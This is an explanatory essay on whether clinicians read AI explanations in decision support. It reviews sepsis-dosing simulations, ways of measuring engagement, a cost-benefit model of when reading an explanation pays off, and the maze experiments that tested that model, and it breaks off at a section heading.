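# Whether clinicians read AI explanations: effort, benefit, fatigue and liability

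## What it means to engage with an AI explanation in clinical work

Clinical decision support systems are programs that give doctors and nurses advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score or a drug dose. Many newer ones use machine-learning models whose workings nobody can read directly, so developers add an explanation, which is whatever the system shows to account for its suggestion. The usual hope is that a clinician who sees why the system suggested something is more likely to notice when it is wrong. This only works if clinicians use the explanation, and they have to fit that in around their other work.

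Suppose a doctor on a morning round in an intensive care unit is seeing a patient with low blood pressure and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A screen by the bed shows a suggested dose of noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that tightens the blood vessels), of 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute, along with less intravenous fluid than he is getting now. The five readings that weighed most in the calculation are listed under the dose, with blood pressure at the top. The doctor has five more patients waiting.

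The scene is invented, but the dose in it is ordinary. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) reports that the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis model, recommends doses below 0.22 micrograms for most of the patients it would put on vasopressors, and that it also tends to recommend less fluid.

The doctor can accept the suggested dose, or ignore it and work out her own from the chart and the patient. She can also read the AI's explanation and compare it with what she knows about the patient to decide whether to accept the suggestion. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes the same options for anyone who works with an AI system. It uses "engaging with the task" for both working alone and checking the AI's suggestion. Engaging with an explanation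 is narrower. It means spending effort on the explanation in order to judge the suggestion, so a doctor who works out the dose alone has not engaged with the explanation, however hard she thinks.

On real wards, clinicians can also consult senior colleagues. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) observed 38 intensive-care doctors on a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline before and after seeing an AI suggestion. The doctors wanted a second opinion in 40 percent of cases before seeing the suggestion, compared with 57 percent after an unsafe suggestion and 36 percent after a safe one.

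### The kinds of explanation

AI explanations for images are usually heat maps. A model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays might highlight in red the part of the lung that most affected its output. Grad-CAM, a common technique for making these maps, works backwards through a neural network to find the regions that raised the output. The map shows the location, but the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow there is infection, fluid or nothing significant.

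A list of weighted features suits predictions made from charts and blood results. SHAP, a popular method for producing such a list, uses a rule from game theory for splitting a payoff among players. It divides the difference between the model's average prediction and the prediction for this patient among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. If the average predicted risk of death is 12 percent and this patient's is 31 percent, the list might show lactate +9, low blood pressure +7, age +6 and good urine output −3, which add up to the 19-point difference. These numbers describe how the model reached its prediction, so a large share for lactate does not mean that lowering the lactate would help.

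Explanations that use similar past cases are closer to how doctors already talk. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used a model that finds the 100 records most similar to a patient's, groups them by treatment, and calculates the share of each group that died in hospital. It recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. A doctor can easily follow that reasoning, but the recommendation depends on which records the model treats as similar. Doctors also don't necessarily like the format. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, asked 19 of the doctors from the London simulation to rate its explanations from 0 to 4. They gave explanations in general 3.2 and a panel showing three influential past cases 1.4.

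Other explanations are written as text. Some systems fill in a fixed rule. In the asthma example in *A Roadmap for Automating Lineage Tracing*, a patient who has had two asthma-related emergency visits in the past year and has an average breathing rate above 25 and no higher than 28 will probably have another emergency visit or hospital stay within twelve months. A language model writes more freely. For the patient on the morning round, it might write, "Pressure has stayed low after two litres of fluid, so a small dose of noradrenaline is preferable to more fluid." This reads like a colleague's note, which is part of its appeal. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that the doctor has to evaluate this rationale too, and that fluent writing is not evidence of a correct answer.

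*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each kind of explanation appeared in 82 studies that tested explanations on users, most of them medically trained. Feature importance, which includes weighted lists and most heat maps, appeared in 58 studies, and examples appeared in 14. Seventeen studies used SHAP and seven used Grad-CAM. Only ten gave explanations purely as text, but the reviewers ran their search in May 2024, which is early for language models.

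### Overreliance and underreliance

Whatever form the explanation takes, the suggestion above it can be right or wrong, and the doctor can accept or reject it. The percentages in the table come from the London simulation, where researchers asked each doctor whether they would stop the suggested dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
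| **Suggestion is right** | Appropriate reliance (71%) | Underreliance (29%) |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Overreliance (17%) | Appropriate reliance (83%) |

Overreliance is the share of wrong suggestions that clinicians accept, and underreliance is the share of right suggestions that they reject. The two rates have different denominators, so neither shows how many errors a ward would see. If the simulation's rates held for a system that was wrong 5 times in 100, clinicians would accept about one wrong dose and reject about 28 right ones for every 100 suggestions.

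Festor and colleagues wrote the simulation's suggestions themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme, so they warn that doctors might stop fewer bad doses in practice. They report in their abstract that doctors rejected 92 percent of the unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who only asked for senior help. A safe dose also isn't necessarily the right one. Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis, so a doctor who stopped a safe dose may have had a good alternative in mind, and the 29 percent figure probably overstates underreliance.

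Doctors also respond to advice in ways the table does not include. In a 2026 experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases with 14 to 16 possible treatments each. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment in 27 percent of decisions, compared with 8 percent for physicians without advice. In another third of decisions, they chose a plan one step away, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor decision. They did this more often when the advice was poor (39 percent) than when it was good (21 percent), while physicians without advice showed the reverse pattern.

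This adapting seems to have helped. The physicians picked a treatment that an expert panel rated best in 56 percent of decisions, compared with 32 percent if they had always followed the advice. Unaided physicians did so in 47 percent, though the difference between 47 and 56 was not statistically significant. The researchers think that disagreement with the system prompted physicians to reconsider the case, which is plausible, but only seven participants across the whole experiment wrote that the advice had made them think harder.

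Scoring each decision as accept or reject would count most of these adapted plans as rejections. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had already seen this problem in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians who talked through their decisions. Some ignored the system throughout, and some relied on part of its advice every time. Others accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole, and a fourth group negotiated, following one part of a recommendation and adjusting or delaying another.

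### Engagement, agreement and trust

One of the unsafe suggestions in the London simulation was a steep rise in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. One doctor might refuse it after working through the explanation and finding no mention of the valves, while another might refuse it at a glance because the dose is absurd. Both reject the suggestion, but only the first has engaged with the explanation. Similarly, one doctor might accept a good suggestion after checking it and another might accept it without checking. Greengrass argues that in evaluation generally, identical decisions can hide very different amounts of thinking.

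Trusting an AI system is different from agreeing with its recommendations. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define trust as perceived confidence in a system's competence, so a doctor can trust a system overall and still reject a particular dose it recommends. In a 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, explanations made clinicians more confident in the AI and in their own decisions, but the clinicians did not seem to follow its recommendations more often.

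Festor and colleagues asked doctors how far they agreed with each dose and, separately, whether they would stop it, because a doctor may dislike a dose without thinking it dangerous.

### How researchers measure engagement

Engagement happens in someone's head, so every measure of it is indirect.

Time is the easiest measure of engagement to record. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, but that included reading the case, looking at the advice and choosing among more than a dozen treatments, so the total doesn't show how long they spent on the advice. Timing the explanation alone would be better, though the timer would keep running while the doctor answered a nurse. It also couldn't distinguish checking from confusion. Some physicians who saw several options at once complained to Sivaraman and colleagues that the options conflicted, and one thought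 that extra detail might slow down ordering while doctors deciphered the system's reasons.

Clicks are easy to collect because hospital record systems log them anyway. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* counted 3,374 openings, over three weeks in 2020, of a summary report that carried the model's score. Each opening shows that somebody went to the page, but they may have read the score or wanted something else there. An unopened explanation is just as hard to interpret, since the doctor may have had no interest in it or may only have balked at the extra step. In *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool*, a test of software for spotting narrowed arteries, two-thirds of physicians stressed the need for fewer clicks. Half the clinicians also found the displayed number hard to interpret, a problem that click counts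 would not show.

Eye-tracking measures engagement more closely. Nagendran and colleagues used glasses with one camera facing outwards and two pointed at the eyes. Printed tags around the room let them assign each fixation, a moment when the eye rests on one spot, to the patient chart, the monitor, the mannequin or one of four explanation panels. The equipment is unreliable, and only half of the 38 doctors in the simulation produced usable data. A panel of dense text also needs more fixations than a bar chart, whether or not it is more helpful. Because doctors can look at a panel while thinking about something else, the researchers also recorded blink rate, which tends to fall as people concentrate.

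Many experiments skip attention and look at whether the decision moved. A common score is

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (suggested dose − initial dose).

A doctor who planned 0.10, saw a suggestion of 0.20 and settled on 0.15 scores one half. A doctor who studied the explanation, found the suggestion wrong and stayed at 0.10 scores zero, the same as a colleague who never looked. In the London simulation, the score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe suggestions, although doctors stopped the unsafe ones nearly three times as often. The score also misses reassurance that leaves a decision unchanged. *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool* quotes a heart-rhythm specialist who tried a tool for predicting arrhythmias: "it hasn't changed my current decision, but the basis is much better".

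Researchers can also measure engagement by self-report, using a questionnaire, but people are unreliable at reporting their own attention. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors rated an explanation and how often they had looked at it. Asking people to think aloud as they work avoids relying on memory, but talking adds mental load and can change how they approach the task.

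Of the 82 studies in the 2025 review, 30 or 31 assessed trust (both numbers appear in the text), 23 assessed how well users did the task, 20 mental effort and 12 speed. The measure on the reviewers' list closest to engagement is curiosity, which covers how motivated a user is to understand the explanation. Three studies assessed it, and one of them logged what users did on the screen.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found only two studies of reliance among 82, but there is more evidence than that on whether clinicians follow bad advice. They define reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine, and they put studies of whether users changed their answers under another heading. They also excluded studies with a simulated AI, such as the London simulation. Their count of three studies of curiosity is harder to attribute to these choices, because researchers have mostly asked clinicians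 what they think of explanations and have seldom observed what they do with them.

### Three views of the choice

Researchers disagree about why doctors read some explanations and skip others. Vasconcelos and colleagues defend the cost-benefit view, on which people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against its expected gain. On this view, each explanation has a reading threshold, the longest time it is worth spending on it. Some critics instead attribute the choice to habit and bias, above all automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Other critics think a doctor's willingness to read is irrelevant, because most explanations don't contain what she would need to check the suggestion.

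## The view that people weigh effort against benefit

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance on AI isn't simply how human minds work. They point out that few people send a suggested auto-reply when answering an important email from their boss. If overreliance were just how minds work, people would accept the machine's wording no matter who was going to read it. On the view that people weigh effort against benefit, a doctor makes the same kind of choice when she decides whether to read the explanation for a suggested dose.

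On this view, skipping an explanation is sometimes reasonable. Designers can also change how often people skip explanations by changing how much effort reading takes or how much readers benefit.

### Origins in economics and psychology

The idea is much older than AI explanations. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people lack the time and mental capacity to search for the best option, so they stop when they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A doctor who satisfices might stop thinking about a dose once it falls within the range she normally uses. She can do this without weighing effort against benefit, as long as she has some standard for good enough.

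John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued that people choose how to decide by compromising between accuracy and effort. They proposed measuring effort by counting elementary mental steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. Suppose a doctor is choosing among four antibiotics on five criteria, including side effects and cost. If she scores every drug on every criterion and weights the scores, she reads 20 values, does 20 multiplications and 16 additions, and makes 3 comparisons. If she takes the drug that does best on the criterion she cares about most, she reads 4 values and makes 3 comparisons. The shortcut will sometimes pick a worse drug, but it saves 52 steps, which may be worthwhile for a minor infection.

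This view assumes that people prefer less mental effort when the benefit is the same. In 1943, Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work" for physical effort: an animal with two equally rewarding options learns to choose the less laborious one. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) found that many writers had extended the law to mental effort, but they found no direct experimental test of that extension, so they ran six experiments.

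In the first, 43 people chose between two decks of cards 500 times. If the number on a card was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour usually stayed the same from card to card, and in the other it usually changed, so they had to switch between the two questions. Nobody told the participants this, but they chose the easier deck 68 percent of the time. They weren't trying to finish early, because they expected to work for a fixed hour. They don't seem to have been avoiding mistakes either, since the 14 people who happened to make more errors on the easier deck chose it 80 percent of the time.

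People showed the same preference when the researchers changed the task. When they could choose between subtractions with and without carrying a digit, they chose the ones without carrying 73 percent of the time. In another experiment, the people who slowed down most when switching questions also avoided switching most. So the same explanation may take more effort for one doctor to follow than for another.

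However, these experiments show only that people avoid mental effort when they give up nothing by doing so. A doctor choosing a dose has to weigh the effort against the patient's safety.

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured how much money people would give up to avoid mental effort. Participants watched letters appear one at a time and had to say whether each matched the letter shown a certain number of places earlier, which is easy at one place back and hard at four. The researchers offered two dollars for repeating a hard version or one dollar for repeating the easiest, then raised or lowered the smaller offer until the participant found the two equally attractive. Each participant then had to repeat one of the tasks they had chosen for the agreed pay, so their choices had real consequences.

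Young adults would give up an average of $1.02 of the two dollars to avoid the four-back version, and older adults would give up $1.60. People also made more errors on the harder versions, but they were paid for keeping up their effort, not for accuracy. They still wanted more money for harder versions after the researchers adjusted for performance. This method, which economists call effort discounting, uses people's choices to infer how much they want to avoid effort, so it doesn't depend on how well they can describe their own effort.

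Participants varied a lot around the averages, with some always taking the easy task and others always taking the hard one. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue that people value effort as well as avoid it, and a doctor who enjoys diagnostic puzzles may find an explanation interesting to read. Kool and colleagues don't think such cases refute their view. They compare people who do crosswords to weightlifters, who find lifting hard but do it for other rewards.

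Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat applied this view to computer decision aids. In *The Use of Information in Decision-Making* (1992), they observed that experiments hadn't borne out designers' assumption that people would use extra computing power to analyse problems in more depth and so decide better. Drawing on research on human decision-making, they suggested that people who are trying to save effort may use a computer to do the same amount of thinking with less work. Their later paper, *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection*, explains how a decision aid affects behaviour by changing how much effort each strategy takes. A designer can therefore encourage people to use a better strategy by making it easier.

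### The framework and its five predictions

Vasconcelos and colleagues apply this principle to AI explanations. They treat accepting a suggestion, checking it and working alone as strategies. Each has drawbacks, such as time and mental effort, and benefits, such as a better result or a reward. A person judges each strategy's value, or subjective utility, and adopts the one with the highest. The researchers say people do this subconsciously. They also acknowledge that the strategies lie on a continuum, so a doctor might check the suggested fluid dose but accept the vasopressor dose without checking it.

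The framework suggests that explanations so often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because they took too much effort to check. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients with calories for each. Checking that list takes about as much work as making the estimate. In another, on reading comprehension, the explanation was more text to read. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos compares such explanations to a professor who explains something complicated in a complicated way. She adds that developers have few ways to produce explanations that are much quicker to check than the task is to do, and suggests that "maybe we need to build some".

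This account of the earlier failures came after the fact, and anyone can find a reason for a null result afterwards. The framework's five predictions are more useful, because they could turn out wrong:

1. As tasks get harder, adding an explanation to the suggestion reduces overreliance more.
2. As an explanation gets easier to understand, overreliance falls.
3. As the reward for a correct answer rises, overreliance falls.
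4. As tasks get harder, people attach more subjective utility to the AI's explanation.
5. As an explanation gets easier to understand, people attach more subjective utility to the AI.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested all five on online workers solving mazes.

On a hard task, a good explanation lets people check the AI's suggestion with less effort than doing the task themselves. On an easy task they could have found the answer themselves, so the explanation saves them little effort. Prediction 1 is the least obvious, since one might expect people to give up on a hard task and accept whatever the AI suggests. Vasconcelos and colleagues agree that this happens when people see only a suggestion, because they can then check it only by doing the task.

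### A formula for the reading threshold

Vasconcelos and colleagues state the framework in words. The formula here is an illustration and not theirs, and the numbers in it are invented. It compares checking a suggestion with accepting it unread. Checking is better when

(1 − p) · d · A − p · f · R > c

where

- p is the chance that the AI is right,
- d is the chance that checking catches and corrects an error,
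- f is the chance that checking leads the doctor to reject a right answer,
- A is the loss from accepting a wrong suggestion,
- R is the loss from rejecting a right one,
- c is the cost of reading the explanation.

The first term is the average loss the doctor avoids by reading the explanation and noticing that the AI is wrong. The second is the average loss she incurs by reading it and talking herself out of a good dose when the AI is right. The reading threshold is the difference between the two.

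Losses can be compared with reading time if both are measured in minutes of effort. If A is 30, the doctor would work for up to 30 minutes to avoid accepting a wrong dose. Suppose R is also 30, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and checking catches 60 percent of errors but leads her to reject 2 percent of right doses. She gains 0.1 × 0.6 × 30 = 1.8 minutes and loses 0.9 × 0.02 × 30 = 0.54 minutes, so the threshold is 1.26 minutes, or about 76 seconds. She should read an explanation that takes one minute but skip one that takes two.

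Changing one input at a time gives quite different thresholds:

| Change to the example | Reading threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 76 seconds |
| The AI is right 98 percent of the time | Below zero |
| Checking catches 30 percent of errors | 22 seconds |
| Checking leads her to reject 10 percent of right doses | Below zero |
| The dose looks odd, so she gives the AI a 50 percent chance of being right | 8.7 minutes |

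A threshold below zero means she would do better not to read the explanation even if reading took no time. A very accurate AI makes few errors for her to catch and gives many right answers that she might change to wrong ones, so improving the AI removes the reason to read its explanations. In this example, that happens once the AI is right about 97 percent of the time. She would then accept every remaining error, which would be the correct choice given these numbers.

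Higher stakes don't necessarily make reading more worthwhile. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, raising both losses to 600 minutes makes reading even less worthwhile, because the good doses that she would reject now matter more too. Reading is easier to justify when accepting a wrong dose is worse than rejecting a right one. If those losses are 60 and 30 minutes respectively, the threshold rises back above zero, though only to 8 seconds. The difference may be larger in practice, since a doctor who rejects a good dose often picks another that is nearly as good. Prediction 3 therefore needs a condition, because a larger reward gives people a reason to check only if checking improves their decisions on average.

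The row for the odd-looking dose matters most for doctors in practice, because they don't treat every suggestion from a system as equally likely to be right. A doctor who can tell at a glance that a dose is unusual can read the explanations for those cases and skip most of the others, though she would still miss errors that look ordinary.

### When working alone is better

The doctor can also ignore the suggestion and work out the dose herself. Suppose this takes w minutes and leaves a chance e that she gets it wrong, with the same loss A. Checking beats working alone when

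c + (1 − p)(1 − d) · A + p · f · R < w + e · A

The left side includes the reading time, the errors she misses and the right doses she rejects. With the numbers from the first example, checking comes to the reading time plus 1.74 minutes. Accepting the dose unread comes to 3 minutes on average, because the AI is wrong one time in ten and each error counts as 30 minutes. If she errs only 2 percent of the time when working alone, that option comes to w plus 0.6 minutes.

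In this table, reading the explanation takes one minute unless the row gives another time. Each figure is the total of time spent and expected losses, in minutes.

| | Accept | Check | Work alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case, 1 minute to work out | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | Work alone |
| Hard case, 10 minutes to work out | 3.0 | 2.7 | 10.6 | Check |
| Hard case, 5-minute explanation | 3.0 | 6.7 | 10.6 | Accept |

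In the easy case she works alone with or without an explanation. In the hard case she would accept the dose without an explanation, but she checks it when given a one-minute explanation, which is prediction 1. If the explanation takes five minutes to understand, she accepts the dose, as prediction 2 implies. Predictions 4 and 5 also follow. The explanation is worth nothing to her in the easy case and about 16 seconds in the hard one, rising to 46 seconds if she can read it in half a minute.

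The hard case in the table assumes that the explanation stays as useful when the case gets harder, which may not be true in medicine. If a difficult patient also makes the explanation difficult to judge, d will fall. If it fell to 30 percent, she would no longer read a one-minute explanation, and prediction 1 would fail for the patients who most need a second look.

### Why would a doctor skip a one-minute explanation?

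Thirty minutes of effort is a low estimate of the harm from a serious error with a vasopressor. If the doctor treats either mistake as a loss of ten hours instead, the threshold in the first example rises from 76 seconds to 25 minutes. Almost any explanation on a bedside screen takes less time than that to read. Yet Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Maia Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians said they had no time for lists of features about individual patients. A clinician who skips a one-minute explanation when the stakes are this high must expect checking to help little, discount the harm, or not be weighing effort against benefit at all.

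She may well expect little benefit from reading the explanation. With losses of 600 minutes, a one-minute explanation is worth reading only if it would catch at least about one error in five. The threshold is that high mostly because checking would spoil some right doses. If checking never did that, catching one error in 60 would be enough. Many explanations could miss the one-in-five threshold. For example, a list showing that lactate weighed heavily in the calculation doesn't tell her whether the dose is right. A defender of this view can therefore accept much of what its critics say about uninformative explanations, and add that doctors are sensible to ignore them.

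She may also think that the AI is very accurate. If she puts its chance of being right above about 96.5 percent, reading the explanation is no longer worth a minute of her time. This would fit another finding from Jacobs and colleagues, that clinicians asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Such evidence helps a doctor estimate the AI's chance of being right, and she needs to read it only once, whereas she has to read an explanation for every patient.

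A less comfortable answer is that the doctor discounts the harm. To skip the explanation for this reason alone, she would have to feel a ten-hour loss as one of less than 24 minutes. This could happen because the harm falls on the patient, it may come days later, and she might expect a nurse or pharmacist to catch a bad dose before it reaches him. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people may also feel gains and losses differently in high-stakes work. They cite prospect theory for this but mistakenly say it gives more weight to gains. The theory gives more weight to losses, so if it applies here, a doctor should be more afraid of a wrong dose and more willing to read the explanation.

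Another possible answer is that the doctor's minute is more valuable spent elsewhere. Kurzban and Myers, in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, argue that the unpleasant feeling of mental effort comes from how the mind represents a task's drawbacks and benefits, including what else the person could be doing. The doctor on the morning round has five more patients waiting. If one of them is getting worse, a minute at the screen could easily be too long. But the minute would have to be about 25 times as valuable elsewhere, which is hard to believe on a quiet ward.

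The most plausible account may be that a clinician learns from experience whether explanations are worth reading and then follows a general policy, rather than weighing effort against benefit for each patient. Kool and colleagues found something similar in their second experiment, where people showed no preference for the easier option during the first five minutes but a strong one by the third five-minute run.

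However, doctors can't easily learn from experience how useful explanations are. With the numbers from the first example, a doctor who read every explanation would catch about six errors in 100 patients, but she might never get confirmation that they were errors, and she would notice the time spent reading all 100. She could easily conclude that explanations are a waste of time when they aren't, and once she stopped reading them, she would have no way to find out she was wrong. If doctors misjudge the benefit in this way, they could still be weighing effort against benefit, but this view is then close to the idea that habit decides whether they read explanations.

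### Can anyone test a subconscious calculation?

The weighing is supposed to be subconscious, so a doctor who denies doing it doesn't refute the view. Her choices may not refute it either. The formula uses only quantities as she perceives them, so if she skips an explanation, a defender can always say that she must have expected little from it. If the view can fit any choice in this way, it doesn't explain why she made the one she did.

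Kool and colleagues faced the same objection, since they allow that many different rewards can outweigh the effort. They reply that when the other rewards are equal, the theory makes a definite prediction that people will choose the less demanding option. The five predictions of Vasconcelos and colleagues work similarly. A researcher doesn't have to know how much a person values a correct answer to raise the reward and see whether overreliance falls.

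Some evidence also suggests that people can respond to effort without knowing it. After the card experiment, 12 participants said they had never noticed that one deck switched questions more often, even when the researchers told them about it. They still chose the easier deck 71 percent of the time. The group was small, though, and four of the 12 didn't favour the easier deck. The experiment also offered no benefit to set against the effort, so participants could have avoided the deck that felt more tiring without weighing anything.

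A later pair of experiments did include a benefit. Participants had to fill or clear a board by adding or removing pieces, and sometimes the board changed suddenly so that the opposite goal became quicker to reach. Switching goals took mental effort. Without pay, people stuck with the slower goal in 43 percent of these cases, but chose the slower goal only 34 percent of the time at the start of a game, when they had nothing to switch from. When the researchers paid for each completed game, the figures were 32 and 30 percent, not a significant difference.

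Payment made people more willing to put in the effort, as the cost-benefit view implies. But people who earned ten cents a game behaved no differently from people who earned one cent. If they were weighing effort against money, the larger payment should have had more effect. Kool and colleagues suggest that one cent had already removed nearly all the avoidance, leaving little for the larger payment to remove. They also admit that they may have had too few participants to see a difference, with only 14 in the one-cent group. Any payment, however small, may also have made people take the game more seriously.

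Researchers can use brain imaging to look for this weighing directly. McGuire and Botvinick (2010), in *Prefrontal cortex, cognitive control, and the registration of decision costs*, ran two experiments that linked part of the prefrontal cortex to registering the effort of demanding decisions. Kool and colleagues describe a related result from the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to rewards. Its response was stronger for larger rewards and weaker when the reward followed more demanding work. This is closer to weighing, since effort and reward affect the same signal. Neither result shows that doctors weigh a minute's reading against the chance of harming a patient.

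Effort discounting lets the view make numerical predictions that can be tested. *The economics of cognitive effort* (2013) argues that some predictions about mental effort may be untestable without such methods. In *Cognitive effort*, Westbrook and Braver (2015) propose defining effort by the choices people make about it. But if effort is defined as whatever people will pay to avoid, then it is true by definition that they avoid it. The informative findings of the 2013 experiment are that people demanded steadily more money as the task got harder, and that those who demanded more also tended to report enjoying thinking less in everyday life. The link with enjoyment was weak, explaining about 10 percent of the differences between people.

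A stricter test on doctors would measure each part of the formula separately. Researchers could have doctors read explanations for suggestions already known to be right or wrong, and record how often reading led them to catch an error or reject a correct dose. They could also ask the same doctors how accurate they thought the system was, and use effort discounting to measure how burdensome they found the reading. The researchers could then use these measurements to predict which explanations each doctor would open on an ordinary shift.

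A hospital could run a simpler test by shortening an explanation so that it takes 20 seconds to read instead of two minutes but exposes errors just as well. If doctors opened it no more often after several weeks, that would be evidence against the view that they weigh effort against benefit, provided they had noticed the change and the explanation could help them catch errors.

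## The maze experiments that tested the cost-benefit view

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze studies with 731 online workers in all. Most of the results fit the predictions, but two expected effects didn't appear. The explanations in the mazes were much easier to check than the ones doctors usually get.

### The maze task

Each participant saw a maze with a starting point and four possible exits, and had to pick the one that could be reached from the start. Easy mazes measured 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Beforehand, six workers tried the mazes without help. The researchers kept only the easy mazes that all six solved, and dropped any medium or hard maze that all six solved.

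The researchers then chose an exit to suggest for each maze and presented it as an AI's suggestion. They made exactly 80 percent of the suggestions right, close to the 83.5 percent that people scored alone in pilot studies, so that nobody had a good reason to defer to the AI or to dismiss it. The main type of explanation was a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

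Participants first solved a few mazes alone and then practised with the AI, learning after each maze whether they had been right. With easy and medium mazes, two of the ten practice suggestions were wrong, so people knew that the AI made mistakes. In the test, they got no feedback and saw 30 mazes with six wrong suggestions, or 15 mazes with three wrong suggestions if the mazes were hard. Random guessing would produce 25 percent overreliance.

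The researchers also tried to keep trust from affecting the results by giving the AI no name and not telling people how accurate it was. In pilot studies, small changes to the screen, such as adding a progress bar or stating the AI's accuracy, had affected the results. A hospital would probably tell its doctors how accurate a system is, so they could behave differently from the people in the experiments even if the explanations were equally clear.

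### Do explanations help more in harder mazes?

In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw lines and the other half saw only the suggested exit. Within each group, half did easy and medium mazes and half did hard ones.

The paper gives its results in log-odds, a statistical unit that doesn't convert directly into percentage points. An earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), gives enough detail to calculate approximate rates. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) The rates in the table are for a typical participant and a typical maze, not averages of what people did. The last column uses the 2023 estimates to show how many times higher the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were without a line, with a 95 percent interval.

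| Mazes | Overreliance without a line | Overreliance with a line | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Medium | 20% | 9% | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Hard | 67% | 27% | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |

The line clearly helped in hard mazes. The researchers had also expected it to help in medium mazes, but the interval there includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. They suggest that the medium mazes weren't hard enough.

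The evidence for Prediction 1, that explanations reduce overreliance more as tasks get harder, is weaker than it looks in the table. In easy mazes, people accepted hardly any wrong suggestions even without a line, so the line could barely reduce overreliance further. Any theory would predict this, because the researchers had picked easy mazes that everybody could solve. The interval for the line's effect in easy mazes is also wide enough to include the effect found in hard ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted no difference in easy mazes and counted this as confirmed, but an interval that wide can't show that two rates are the same. They don't report a direct test of whether the line helped more in hard mazes than in easy ones.

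People who saw no line accepted many more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The researchers had expected this, and they read it as people choosing to rely on the AI when the work gets harder. But someone could also try to solve a maze, get lost and take the AI's exit as a last resort, which would count as overreliance even though they made the effort.

The other failed prediction concerned need for cognition, a trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. If effort matters, people who enjoy thinking should check suggestions with or without a line, so the line should help them less. The researchers didn't find this pattern in hard mazes. They found it in medium mazes, but in an analysis they hadn't planned.

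Other experiments have had mixed results on how need for cognition matters. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that screens that made people think before they could accept a suggestion helped people high in this trait more. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) found that such people also gained more from explanations. But Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of single predictions helped people low in need for cognition to rely on the AI more appropriately.

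### Making explanations harder or easier to check

To test prediction 2, the researchers gave 170 new participants the path in words, such as "left, up, right, up", and compared them with the 170 who had already seen lines. The two groups joined at different stages, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to lines or words.

In both medium and hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with written directions as with a line showing the path. This is some of the best evidence for the cost-benefit view, because the two describe the same path and differ mainly in how much work they take to follow. However, a person tracing written directions through a 50-by-50 maze can easily lose her place, so the directions may have made errors harder to catch, as well as making checking more tiring.

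The written directions neither reduced nor increased overreliance at any difficulty compared with no explanation. This result counts against the idea that people trust an AI more just because it gives an explanation, at least in this task.

The researchers then looked for a way to make errors so obvious that nobody would accept them. They hadn't registered any predictions for this study, which compared 286 people on hard mazes, 255 of them from the earlier studies. For 16 new participants, the line stopped when it reached a wall. For the other 15, the line turned blue after crossing the wall, and none of these 15 accepted a wrong suggestion.

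Even if 18 percent of workers would sometimes accept a wrong suggestion marked in blue, a group as small as fifteen would include none of them about one time in 20. The line that stopped at the wall worked better than no explanation, but not clearly better than an ordinary line.

Because the researchers knew when the AI was wrong, the blue line could also mark the error, which most real explanations can't do. If a medical system could detect its own errors this reliably, it could withhold the bad suggestion instead. The result does suggest that people rarely follow an AI once they know it's wrong, so automation bias can't simply mean obeying the machine no matter what.

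### Paying people to be right

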